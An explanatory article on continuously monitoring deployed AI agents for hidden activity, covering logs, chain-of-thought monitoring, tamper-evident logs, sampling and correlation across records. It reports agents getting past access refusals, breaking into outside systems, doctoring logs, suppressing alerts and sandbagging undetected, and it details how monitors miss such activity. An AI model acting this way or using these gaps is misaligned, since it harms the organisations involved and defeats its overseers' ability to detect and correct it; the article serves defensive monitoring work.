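# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems for hidden activity

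## What continuous monitoring is and what developers cannot see

Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems means recording what the systems do in ordinary use and routinely searching the records for behaviour that nobody asked for. Companies monitored ordinary software in a similar way long before modern AI. Monitoring has become harder with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, opening websites and calling other software. An agent may take many steps between the request and the answer, and the person who made the request usually sees only the answer.

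OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had entered Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The Indian Express reports that one agent, researching public spending on medicines, was refused access to the figures by one route, tried another, and reached a non-public part of a Medicare statistics portal. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI noticed in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity because of a different incident. Some record of the run had therefore existed for about two months, but either nobody had read it or no reader had recognised the problem. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the monitoring should have treated a refusal followed by another attempt as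 a warning sign.

### Deployment, hidden activity and passive sensing

Hidden activity is any action of an AI system that its developer does not directly observe when it happens, whatever the motive. Examples include an agent wiping its own logs and an agent doing exactly what a customer wants on the customer's laptop. Most hidden activity is presumably harmless, like the second example. The usual unit for counting it is the run, which is one session of an agent from receiving a task to finishing it, including its messages, reasoning and tool calls (the requests it sends to other software).

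*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application". It defines monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, "potentially" continuous, such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. This includes measurement of the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not of wider matters such as economic trends. Even a yearly survey of users could qualify, so continuous monitoring for hidden activity is a small part of what this definition covers.

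Under the definition, the users can be the developer's own staff. A coding agent that a developer's engineers rely on every day is in working operation, and developers do monitor such agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI checked tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. The Australian case falls outside the definition because the model was still in training and evaluation. It is still evidence about monitoring, since the agent was acting on live websites and the developer had to find out from records what had happened.

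Monitoring of this kind relies on passive sensors, such as logs of tool calls, network logs or decoy servers that no legitimate task would lead to. These record whatever activity reaches them, while a test before release puts a model into a situation the tester has chosen. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why testing alone is not enough. Controlled environments leave out much of real use, and the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently elsewhere. The last reason probably matters most for hidden activity, because more tests of the same sort would not remove it. Passive sensing has the weakness that someone reading a log from ordinary use does not know whether it contains anything to find, whereas a tester knows what she planted.

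Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational, or whether the infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors, or whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security, or whether it is secure against attacks and misuse
- compliance, or whether it keeps to laws, standards and controls
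- large-scale impacts, or whether it promotes human flourishing

The security category deals most directly with hidden activity. The NIST report places the detection of deceptive behaviour there, and its sample questions for the category include whether a model is trying to subvert its monitoring. However, the report defines the category in terms of vulnerability to "adversarial attacks and misuse", which describes people attacking or abusing the system rather than an agent overstepping on its own initiative. Compliance covers some of these cases, since an agent that gets around an access control has broken a rule whatever its reasons. Operational monitoring produces many of the logs in which hidden activity would appear, though it does not look for that activity. The other categories are only marginally relevant. NIST's *New Report*, a summary page from March 2026, lists methods for detecting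 deceptive behaviour among the underexplored areas.

### Five places out of the developer's sight

Whether a developer can learn of an action afterwards depends on whether a record exists, who holds it and whether anyone reads it.

The simplest gap is in records that the developer holds but nobody has reviewed. When OpenAI began to review what its agents had done on outside systems, it had around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to go through and expected the work to take months, as Mint reported in *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. By then, the company had told over a hundred organisations about possible unauthorised activity. The Indian Express puts the cost of the review at more than $500,000 a day, with AI systems already helping to sift the data. At that rate, ninety days of review would cost at least $45 million. A developer can close this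 kind of gap with enough time and money, provided that the archive is complete.

Once an agent runs on a customer's own machine, or under an account whose data the developer has agreed not to keep, the developer may have nothing to read. The customer may have a record, and may or may not look at it. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 index of developers' transparency, which found that developers learn how people use their models only if the firm that deploys a model monitors its use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. Activity logs can contain personal data that the firm cannot legally share without consent, and privacy commitments to enterprise customers can also block sharing. If the developer deletes each request after answering it and the customer logs nothing, no record survives. Employers have a similar problem when staff use personal accounts to ask AI services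 work questions, because the provider may then hold a record that the employer doesn't know about.

When an agent acts on other people's websites and tools, the record is usually split between the developer and the site's operator. The developer has the request the agent sent, if it logs tool calls. The operator has a server log of the visit and whatever the visit changed, but may not know that the visitor was an AI agent or whose agent it was. Rao and colleagues note that identifiers for AI agents are not yet standard or mature. Agents may also reach a site through intermediaries. In one of the Australian incidents, according to IT-Online, OpenAI's agents fetched statistics through third-party browsing and download services, so the source site's log would presumably show requests from those services. Sometimes the whole environment belongs to another organization. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular,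 an outside firm that tests its models, ran evaluations that it intended to keep off the internet, but a misconfiguration let the models reach it. Site operators who read their logs do so for their own security and have no particular reason to tell a developer what they find.

Exchanges between agents are harder to see because each agent's record can look innocent. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arora told The Indian Express that no single agent looked suspicious and that the danger emerged only in the group as a whole. In such a case, any records the developer has are scattered over hundreds of runs, and a monitor that scores each run separately will not connect them. When the agents belong to two companies,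 each company has a record of only half the exchange. Arora says that good tools for monitoring such interactions do not really exist yet.

Finally, some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot monitor that copy. Records exist only if the person running it chooses to keep them, and there may be no central body that could read them. A participant in one of NIST's workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues, called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer might gain access to a customer's logs through a new contract, and can get through an archive with more computing power, but has no similar solution for a copy on a stranger's server.

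### From sensor to response

When a record exists, it passes through several steps before anyone can act on it. Suppose an agent asks a website for a file, is refused, and then gets the file by using a password it found. A sensor, in this case a log of tool calls, records both requests. A program on the same machine sends the entries to a central store as telemetry, the general name for records that a running system transmits automatically. The store joins them with records from other sensors, so that the refusal and the later success appear as parts of one run. A monitor, often an AI model, reads the joined record and scores how suspicious it is, and a high score produces an alert. During triage, a person or another program decides whether to dismiss the alert, investigate it or act. The response might be to stop the run, take away the agent's access or warn the website's owner.

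This chain can break at any point. The agent may act through a channel that has no sensor, or it may alter the log. About a fifth of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to doctor the logs of their actions, according to the investigation that Arora cited to The Indian Express. The network can lose entries in transit, and a privacy rule can prevent them from leaving the customer's systems. If the store files the two requests under different identifiers, the monitor receives the refusal and the later download as unrelated events, and neither is remarkable on its own.

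A monitor can also fail when it has the full record. METR, an AI safety research organisation, has described a monitor that reviews each action before an agent takes it, and pauses the evaluation for human review if the action looks harmful. According to The Indian Express, METR found that an action could fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or be wrongly cleared by a human reviewer. Arora adds that present systems are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm, and the use of permitted tools for purposes nobody intended. He also describes agents that gradually acquire more tools and access without anyone reassessing whether the original task still justifies them. Much of this results from unclear permissions. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," he told the newspaper,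 and many organisations never write the boundary down.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule under which OpenAI halts a flagged process unless its teams can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule applies only after an alert. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked actions after they had happened, and that OpenAI eventually aims to check them beforehand. The detection delay is the time from the start of an activity to its recognition by someone able to act. In the Australian case, it was about two months.

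To a manager, a regulator or the owner of the website, nearly all of these failures look the same as a month in which every agent behaved well. A missing sensor, a lost log entry or a monitor with the wrong criteria produces no alert, and a wrongly dismissed alert goes no further than the monitoring team. The losses also compound. Even if each of the six links independently passes on 90% of the harmful events that reach it, only about 53% (0.9⁶) of all harmful events lead to a response.

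### Measuring a monitor on 1,000 runs

A few standard quantities describe how well a chain of this kind works. To define them, suppose that agents complete 1,000 runs, 20 of them harmful, and that the monitor reads 800 of the runs.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and flagged | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Read, not flagged | 4 | 735 | 739 |
| Never read | 4 | 196 | 200 |
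| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Coverage is the share of all activity that a sensor records and a monitor reads, here 80%. Recall is the share of harmful events that the monitoring flags, 12 of 20, or 60%. A developer that counted only the runs a monitor read would get 12 of 16 and report 75%, so it matters which runs a published recall figure includes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the monitoring flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, 12 of 61, or about 20%. About four in five alerts are false even though the false-positive rate is fairly low, and precision gets worse as the harmful event becomes rarer.

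No developer has this whole table for its own systems. It has the 61 alerts and can learn through careful triage that 12 of them were real. It knows that 739 runs raised no alert and that 200 went unread, but not that each of those groups contains four harmful runs. It can therefore calculate precision, and it can estimate the false-positive rate closely because almost every run is harmless when harm is rare. Recall and the base rate require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what really happened, which the alerts do not supply. Harm happens to be as common in the unread runs here as in the others, but a developer cannot assume this, since runs may go unread because they took place somewhere unusual. The developer can calculate even coverage only if it knows how many runs there were, which it does not for a model with published weights.

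## What logs, telemetry and outside sensors record

A monitor can only read what a log or sensor has recorded. An agent uses many systems that keep their own logs, such as the software that runs it, the server that checks its permissions, the network and the machine it runs on. These logs differ in how much of the agent's activity they contain and how easily the agent could change them.

### Prompts, outputs and tool calls

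The fullest record usually comes from the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and carries out tool calls. Microsoft advises developers to log prompts and responses, the documents an agent retrieved and their sources, the tools it called, the arguments it passed to them, and the permissions in effect at the time. It gives the example of a research agent that fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the text to an email agent, which then forwards confidential documents to outsiders. Nothing in the system fails, so standard health measures such as error counts and response times look normal. A log of the retrieved text would contain the instructions that caused the leak.

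Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose what to log for fourteen categories of threat. For a retrieved document, they would record its identity, source, age and a fingerprint of the excerpt, so that a reviewer can later detect an unexpected change. For a tool's output, they would check each field against its expected type, because a field that should hold only "true" or "false" should not contain a sentence. Their proposal mostly concerns outsiders who attack the system through its inputs. An agent that oversteps on its own initiative may have ordinary inputs, and its tool calls are then the better place to look.

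A tool-call log is of little use without the arguments of each call. An email entry, for example, is hard to judge without the recipient and the attachment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a draft internet standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) leaves such arguments out of its seven minimum audit fields. The log also tends to miss what happens inside a tool. If an agent writes and runs a script, the harness records the command that started the script but may not record the websites the script visited.

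Log entries can go missing without any tampering. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, exactly as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither it nor the rejection. With one model, 19 of 28 runs had gaps of this kind or similar ones caused by a rejected argument, and each of the records looked complete.

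A harness often writes its log on the machine where the agent works, so an agent that can edit files there may also be able to change the log deliberately, unless the harness immediately sends each entry elsewhere. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Identity, network and machine logs

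An authorization server decides whether an agent may use a service. Its log typically records each login, the credential used, the permissions granted and any refused attempts. An agent that tries a password it found leaves an entry under the password owner's name. If the agent misuses a permission it legitimately holds, the entry looks like normal use. The server is usually a separate machine that another team controls, so the agent would have to break in to alter the log.

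Network logs record which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data passed between them. They include traffic from scripts and other programs that the harness doesn't track. Most traffic is encrypted, so its content is missing from the logs unless the organization routes it through an intermediary that decrypts it. Work that stays on one machine doesn't appear in them. An agent can rarely edit a log on network equipment, but it can make its traffic look ordinary, even unintentionally. OpenAI's agents may have done this in the Australian case by using third-party download services.

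The operating system of the agent's machine can record which programs started, what commands started them and which files they opened. These host and process logs capture much of what a tool-call log misses when an agent runs a script. They contain little about actions on a remote service, so an hour of work in a web browser may appear as a single running program. They are also among the easier records to tamper with, because an agent with administrator rights can stop the logging or delete the logs.

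Counts of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), processor time and electricity use are much cruder signals because they measure the amount of work but not its content. Microsoft notes that usage figures can reveal unauthorised use, and a second copy of a model running overnight on a company's chips should show up in them. But a harmful email takes no more computing than a harmless one. Software can falsify a token count more easily than a reading from a separate electricity meter, though an agent might still hide a large job among other large ones.

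A decoy is a resource, such as a server, file or password, that no legitimate task requires, so almost any entry in its log is suspicious. The log records who touched the decoy, when, and what they tried. It records nothing about an agent that never comes across the decoy, or one that recognises it and stays away. A later section covers what decoys have caught in practice.

Other organizations also hold useful records, such as website operators' server logs and the copies of requests that a model provider may keep. Dai and colleagues compared one provider's stored copies with a log they had kept outside the harness, and the two matched byte for byte. The agent normally cannot reach these records, but the investigator needs the other organization's cooperation to read them.

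### One email in two logs

Zhao works through a hypothetical case in which a law firm's agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each outgoing attachment in advance by recording a permission, called a grant, on the authorization server. Each grant names the recipient and the file. The table below combines the records of one such task. The times and grant number in the last three rows are Zhao's, and the other details are illustrative.

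| Time | Actor | Action | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01:40 | Employee | Asks for a summary to send to outside counsel | Agent | Agent starts the task |
| 10:01:42 | Agent | Reads folder | File server | Six documents returned |
| 10:01:50 | Agent | Requests summary | Model provider | Summary returned |
| 10:02:11 | Employee | Approves grant g-5531 | Authorization server | Grant covers this recipient and file |
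| 10:02:14 | Agent | Sends email with attachment | Mail gateway | Gateway accepts it |
| 10:02:15 | Mail gateway | Delivers email | Outside counsel | File matches the grant |

A network log of the same task might look like this:

| Time | From | To | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01:40 | Employee's laptop | Agent's server | 2 KB |
| 10:01:42 | Agent's server | File server | 3 KB |
| 10:01:50 | Agent's server | Model provider | 95 KB |
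| 10:02:11 | Employee's laptop | Authorization server | 4 KB |
| 10:02:14 | Agent's server | Mail gateway | 210 KB |
| 10:02:15 | Mail gateway | Outside counsel's mail server | 211 KB |

An investigator with only the network log would know that an email of a certain size went to the counsel's mail server, but not what it contained, what the employee had asked for or whether anyone had approved the attachment.

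Two days later in Zhao's case, the agent emails an attachment to a press address. The employee has clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the authorization server has no grant for the email. On the network, this email differs from the approved one mainly in its destination and in the missing connection to the authorization server. Nobody would find the missing connection odd without knowing the policy. The agent's log contains the confirmation, which might reassure a careless reader. Only the authorization server's log establishes that the email broke the policy, and only if that log is complete. The firm lost that server's log for the hour of a third email while moving its storage, so Zhao concludes that nobody can decide whether the third email was permitted.

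### What a chain of thought can reveal

None of the logs above contains the agent's reasons. A command to delete files looks the same whether the agent is clearing space or destroying evidence. The chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, may reveal which it is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, had it been running. This is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI was judging its own system after the fact, but the claim seems plausible for agents that discussed their plans openly.

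The difficulty is that the monitored model writes this record itself. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for it to be useful:

1. The model has to reason in text in order to do complex tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
4. A monitor that reads the text catches harmful behaviour.
5. The text improves detection compared with reading the actions alone.

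An agent's reasoning can be hard to read even when the agent isn't trying to hide it. When OpenAI reported on agents that had suppressed monitoring alerts, it printed the agents' original reasoning alongside plain-language versions, presumably because few readers could have followed the originals.

The third condition, often called faithfulness, can fail in at least three ways, and no single test detects all of them. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A model may also use the text as scratch space, so that writing the words helps the computation although the words do not describe it. To test for this, researchers alter the reasoning and see whether performance falls as expected. Finally, a model may hide information in its choice of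 words, which is called steganography. Researchers test for this by rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the exact wording carried information.

There is evidence that the record is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible. Anthropic's results are more mixed. Claude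 Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version, but Anthropic's tests for unfaithful reasoning show some improvement in more powerful models.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three possible causes: training that penalises a model when a monitor objects to its reasoning, accidental exposure of the reasoning to whatever grades the answers, and latent reasoning, in which the model reasons in internal numbers instead of text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

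OpenAI qualifies its findings. They come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, it has seen no evidence of steganography, and in its evaluations Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. Davies and Bearman add that a model able to control its reasoning may not hide anything, and that if it did, it would have to complete its task at the same time. These points are reasonable, but they concern how often models hide their reasoning now, and a monitoring system has to work even when a model does hide it. A chain of thought that describes a plan to evade a control is a good reason to investigate, but a harmless-looking one is much weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. OpenAI says that developers also need auditing methods beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

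Customers may not receive a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models only summaries, and that Google displayed the full reasoning in its own console but returned only a signed token to customers' programs. Anthropic had a setting that returned the raw text. A firm could therefore log everything it received from a model and still have no record of the full reasoning.

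### Shared formats for agent traces

Logs from different tools are easier to combine if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. In these formats, a span records one timed operation, such as a tool call, and linked spans make up a trace of the whole task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardise names for operations such as invoking an agent, executing a tool or retrieving a document, and for fields such as the model, the agent's identifier and the number of tokens.

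When software records that it has invoked an agent, the conventions always require only the type of operation and the provider. The software should also add identifiers for the agent and the conversation when it has them. Recording the messages and the developer's instructions to the model is "opt-in", so a company can follow the conventions without keeping anything the agent read or wrote.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and by 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release there, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). The project stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search them, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. Version 1.37 also renamed the field for the provider,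 so a search that uses the old name will miss newer records. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing tools not to switch versions by default, so two tools in one company can both follow its advice and still produce incompatible records.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The requirement applies from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao observes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. In August 2026, an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

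### Sampling, triggers and retention

Keeping every record is expensive, so many systems keep only a sample. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate the rate of a common problem, such as a tool that fails in 5% of runs, but a sample can easily miss a rare one. If an agent stole a password in only one run, a system that keeps 1% of runs at random has a 1% chance of keeping that run. Even if there were twenty such runs, the chance of keeping at least one of them would be only about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

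What the system samples also matters. When an agent is refused a file and then gets it with a password it found, a reader needs both log entries to see what happened. A system that keeps a random 10% of individual entries keeps both 1% of the time, while one that keeps 10% of whole runs keeps both 10% of the time.

Many systems decide at the start of an operation whether to keep its record. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that tools should supply at that point because they can matter for sampling: the type of operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of these fields indicates whether the server will refuse the request or what the agent will do next. A system that decides after a run ends can give priority to keeping suspicious runs, but it has to store every run until then. For Astra, OpenAI instead monitors entire runs inside the company, including the chain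 of thought, and all external use that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

Event-driven logging saves a detailed record only when a specified event occurs, such as a refused login or a change of permissions. It uses little storage and produces far less material to read, but it misses events that nobody thought to specify. As a compromise, a system can hold a record of everything for a short time and save the preceding minutes whenever a trigger occurs, though this still loses any activity that sets off no trigger.

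Retention periods also limit what investigators can review. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions about two months after they happened, so a company that deleted its logs after thirty days would have had none left to review. Keeping logs longer increases the risk of exposing personal or confidential data, which prompts and tool outputs often contain. Microsoft recommends explicit agreements about what to keep and for how long, to balance investigators' needs against privacy and legal duties. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the content of old entries but keeps a record that each decision was made and its outcome. An investigator could then still establish that an agent had made a request and been refused.

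### Hash-chained logs and missing entries

Someone who can edit a log can remove the evidence from it. Hash chaining is the usual way to make such edits detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different fingerprint. In aiAuthZ, each row stores its position in the log, the hash of the previous row and its own hash. If *r*ᵢ is the content of row *i* and *H* is the hash function, the row's own hash is

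*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *r*ᵢ)

Suppose that a log has three rows:

1. A server refuses the agent a file. The system computes *h*₁ from a fixed starting value, the number 1 and the content of the row.
2. The agent gets the file with a password it found. The system computes *h*₂ from *h*₁, the number 2 and the new content.
3. The agent sends its report, and the system computes *h*₃ from *h*₂ in the same way.

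If someone later rewrites row 2 so that the user appears to have supplied the password, the new text no longer gives *h*₂. If they also replace *h*₂, the new value doesn't match the copy in row 3. If they delete row 2, the numbering has a gap and the copy of *h*₂ in row 3 no longer matches the row before it.

However, an intruder who controls the whole log can rewrite row 2 and recompute every later hash, leaving no visible break in the chain. Regularly copying the latest hash to a place the intruder cannot reach makes such changes detectable. Because *h*₃ depends on all three rows, one saved copy of it exposes a later change to any of them. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes such a log for robots, points out that the interval between copies determines how much recent history someone could remove unnoticed, and suggests a copy after every privileged action in high-risk uses. The copies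 must also be kept somewhere independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator if it runs the append-only log itself.

These safeguards protect only entries that exist. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a hash chain to a harness and then making the harness write false records. In fourteen runs it left out a reply from the model, and in fourteen others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

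Zhao gives a short proof that better cryptography cannot reveal an action that an agent leaves out of its own log. In one possible month, an agent sends two approved emails. In another, it sends the same two and a third that nobody approved, but its log omits the third. The logs for the two months are identical, including every hash and signature, so no method that reads only the agent's log can distinguish them. An independent record can, if it is something like the log of a mail gateway that every email must pass through. The gateway's log still may not show who sent the extra email. In Zhao's law firm example, the gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account and the agent's signed log lists three, but people share the account, so one of them may have sent the fourth.

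Altered log entries are easier to find by comparing two logs than by reading one carefully. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 records. The most reliable of three AI models detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records, while a panel of people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness, at the points where the harness contacted the model and acted on its surroundings, and compared the two logs automatically. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The researchers ran these tests in a sandbox they controlled, where they knew which points the activity had to pass through. In ordinary use, an agent may find a route that the second log doesn't cover.

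## Why monitoring depends on central processing

Central processing means bringing records from many sensors to one place, where programs and people join, score and review them. A centre is expensive and creates its own risks, but some hidden activity does not appear in any single record and can be found only by comparing records, which requires having them together.

### Activity that appears only across records

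Suppose a monitor raises an alert whenever a run contains five refused logins. An agent tries one password on a payroll account in each of its 40 runs over eight days. Each run contains a single refusal, which looks like an expired password, so the monitor raises no alert. A search of all the runs for refusals on that account would return 40 entries. The developer could instead lower the limit to one refusal per run, but the monitor would then flag every ordinary login error.

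A shared credential can leave even less evidence in each record. Suppose a company issues an access key to one agent for one task, and other agents find the key and use it in 30 more runs. The key is valid, so the service accepts it and each run looks normal. The number of runs is suspicious, but a program can count them only if it has all their records.

Agents can also exchange messages in ways that look like ordinary work, such as when one saves a file in shared storage and another opens it. A list of everyone who read or changed the file might show that agents with unrelated tasks were using it to exchange notes, much as OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face case.

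Competition regulators have long dealt with activity of this kind. Companies that rig bids may take turns winning contracts, and each contract can look competitive because several firms bid and the cheapest wins. The turn-taking appears only across many contracts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how authorities search large collections of bids for such patterns and then audit suspicious cases in depth. It also cites a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating at all. A monitor that searched for secret messages would have found none, and only the prices taken together would have revealed the problem. According to the paper, collusion thrives where outside monitoring is weak or fragmented.

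### Joining the records

Machines stamp log entries with the time on their own clocks, so a centre has to correct for differences between the clocks before it can put events in order. In Zhao's law firm example, the employee approves the email three seconds before the agent sends it. If the mail gateway's clock ran five seconds slow, the email would appear to come before its approval and to break the firm's policy. Regularly setting the machines' clocks from a common time server can prevent this. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, a third-party summary of an earlier NIST guide to incident response, includes synchronising clocks in its advice, alongside linking related events and deciding how long to keep logs.

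The centre must then link each agent's identities across the logs. An agent may appear as a run number in the harness's log, a service account in the authorization server's log and a machine address in the network log. To connect them, the centre needs a record of which run used which account and address, and when. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue these identities before an incident, including access keys, service accounts and the tokens that let one service act for another. A harness can also attach the run number to each request, but a script the agent writes may not include it.

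At this step, the centre may treat two agents that share an account as one, or treat one agent that switches to another key as two. Copies and new versions make identification harder. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a penalised "Model A" with a barely altered "Model A.1" that has no history. A firm that rigs bids cannot change its identity as easily.

Next, a program groups events that have something in common, such as a target, a credential, a file or a destination. What it finds depends on the feature it groups by and the period it covers. Grouping by credential would expose the shared access key but not the shared file. An eight-day search finds all 40 refusals on the payroll account, but a one-day search finds only about five. The program can't simply compare every run with every other, because even 1,000 runs form 499,500 pairs, so it usually starts with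 exact matches.

The centre then scores each group. A simple score compares the number of events with the number expected. If one run in 100 normally contains a refused login on the payroll account, 40 runs would contain 0.4 refusals on average, so 40 refusals are far more than chance would explain. An AI monitor can also read the grouped entries in order and judge whether they look like parts of one plan.

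Finally, a person reviews the groups with the highest scores. The reviewer receives one case with 40 refusals attached instead of 40 separate alerts, and can look for an innocent cause. For example, a scheduled job that still used an old password would produce much the same pattern as a patient intruder.

Records from different organizations are harder to join because people describe the same thing in different words. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its online incident reporting form so that its analysts could connect attacks on different organizations to one campaign. The form now has more specific questions about how an incident happened and uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This helps only with incidents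 that somebody has noticed and reported, so it would not reveal a campaign in which each step looked harmless to the organization that recorded it.

### Two of five sensors

Joining records can also reduce errors when every sensor has some evidence. Suppose five sensors observe each run, each with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and the centre raises an alert when at least two of them fire. Suppose also that the sensors are independent, meaning that among harmful runs, a miss by one sensor does not change the chance of a miss by another, and that the same holds for false alarms among harmless runs.

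If each sensor fires with probability *p*, the chance that at least two fire is one minus the chance that none fires and the chance that exactly one does:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

For a harmful run, *p* is 0.6, which gives 1 − 0.010 − 0.077, or about 0.91. For a harmless run, *p* is 0.01, which gives about 0.001. The table compares this rule with others.

| Rule for an alert | Recall | False-positive rate | False alerts per 100,000 harmless runs |
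|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor on its own | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| At least one of five | 0.99 | 0.049 | 4,901 |
| At least two of five | 0.91 | 0.00098 | 98 |
| At least three of five | 0.68 | 0.00001 | 1 |

The two-of-five rule detects about 50% more harmful runs than a single sensor, with about a tenth as many false alerts. Adjusting one sensor rarely achieves this, because making it more sensitive normally increases both detections and false alerts.

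The threshold is two sensors because a single firing is weak evidence when the other four stay silent. Exactly one sensor fires in 7.7% of harmful runs and 4.8% of harmless ones, so this result is only 1.6 times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. Exactly two fire in 23% of harmful runs and 0.097% of harmless ones, so that result is about 240 times as likely in a harmful run.

Real sensors vary in quality, so a centre would normally weight them differently. If only a decoy server fires, for example, the centre should probably raise an alert, but a strict two-of-five rule would not.

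### When sensors fail together

The calculation depends heavily on the sensors being independent. Suppose that in 20% of harmful runs the agent uses a route that none of the five sensors covers, and that each sensor has a recall of 0.75 in the rest. Each sensor still has an overall recall of 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75), so a developer who tested them separately would notice no difference. The two-of-five rule now finds 98% of the harmful runs that the sensors can detect, but only 79% of all harmful runs. Even alerting whenever any sensor fires would find at most 80%.

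False alarms can coincide too. Suppose half of each sensor's false alarms come from the same unusual but harmless event, such as a large software update that sets off all five. The false-positive rate of the two-of-five rule then rises from 0.001 to about 0.005. If all five sensors only ever fired together, they would be no better than one.

Sensors often share a cause of failure. Five monitors that read the same tool-call log will all miss an action that the log omits. An agent with administrator rights might disable several sensors on its machine at once. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Several copies of one model with different instructions may well overlook the same things,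 and may share weaknesses with the agent they monitor.

One remedy is to use sensors that work differently. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, joint guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 recommends that incident investigators have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from outside the original model's family.

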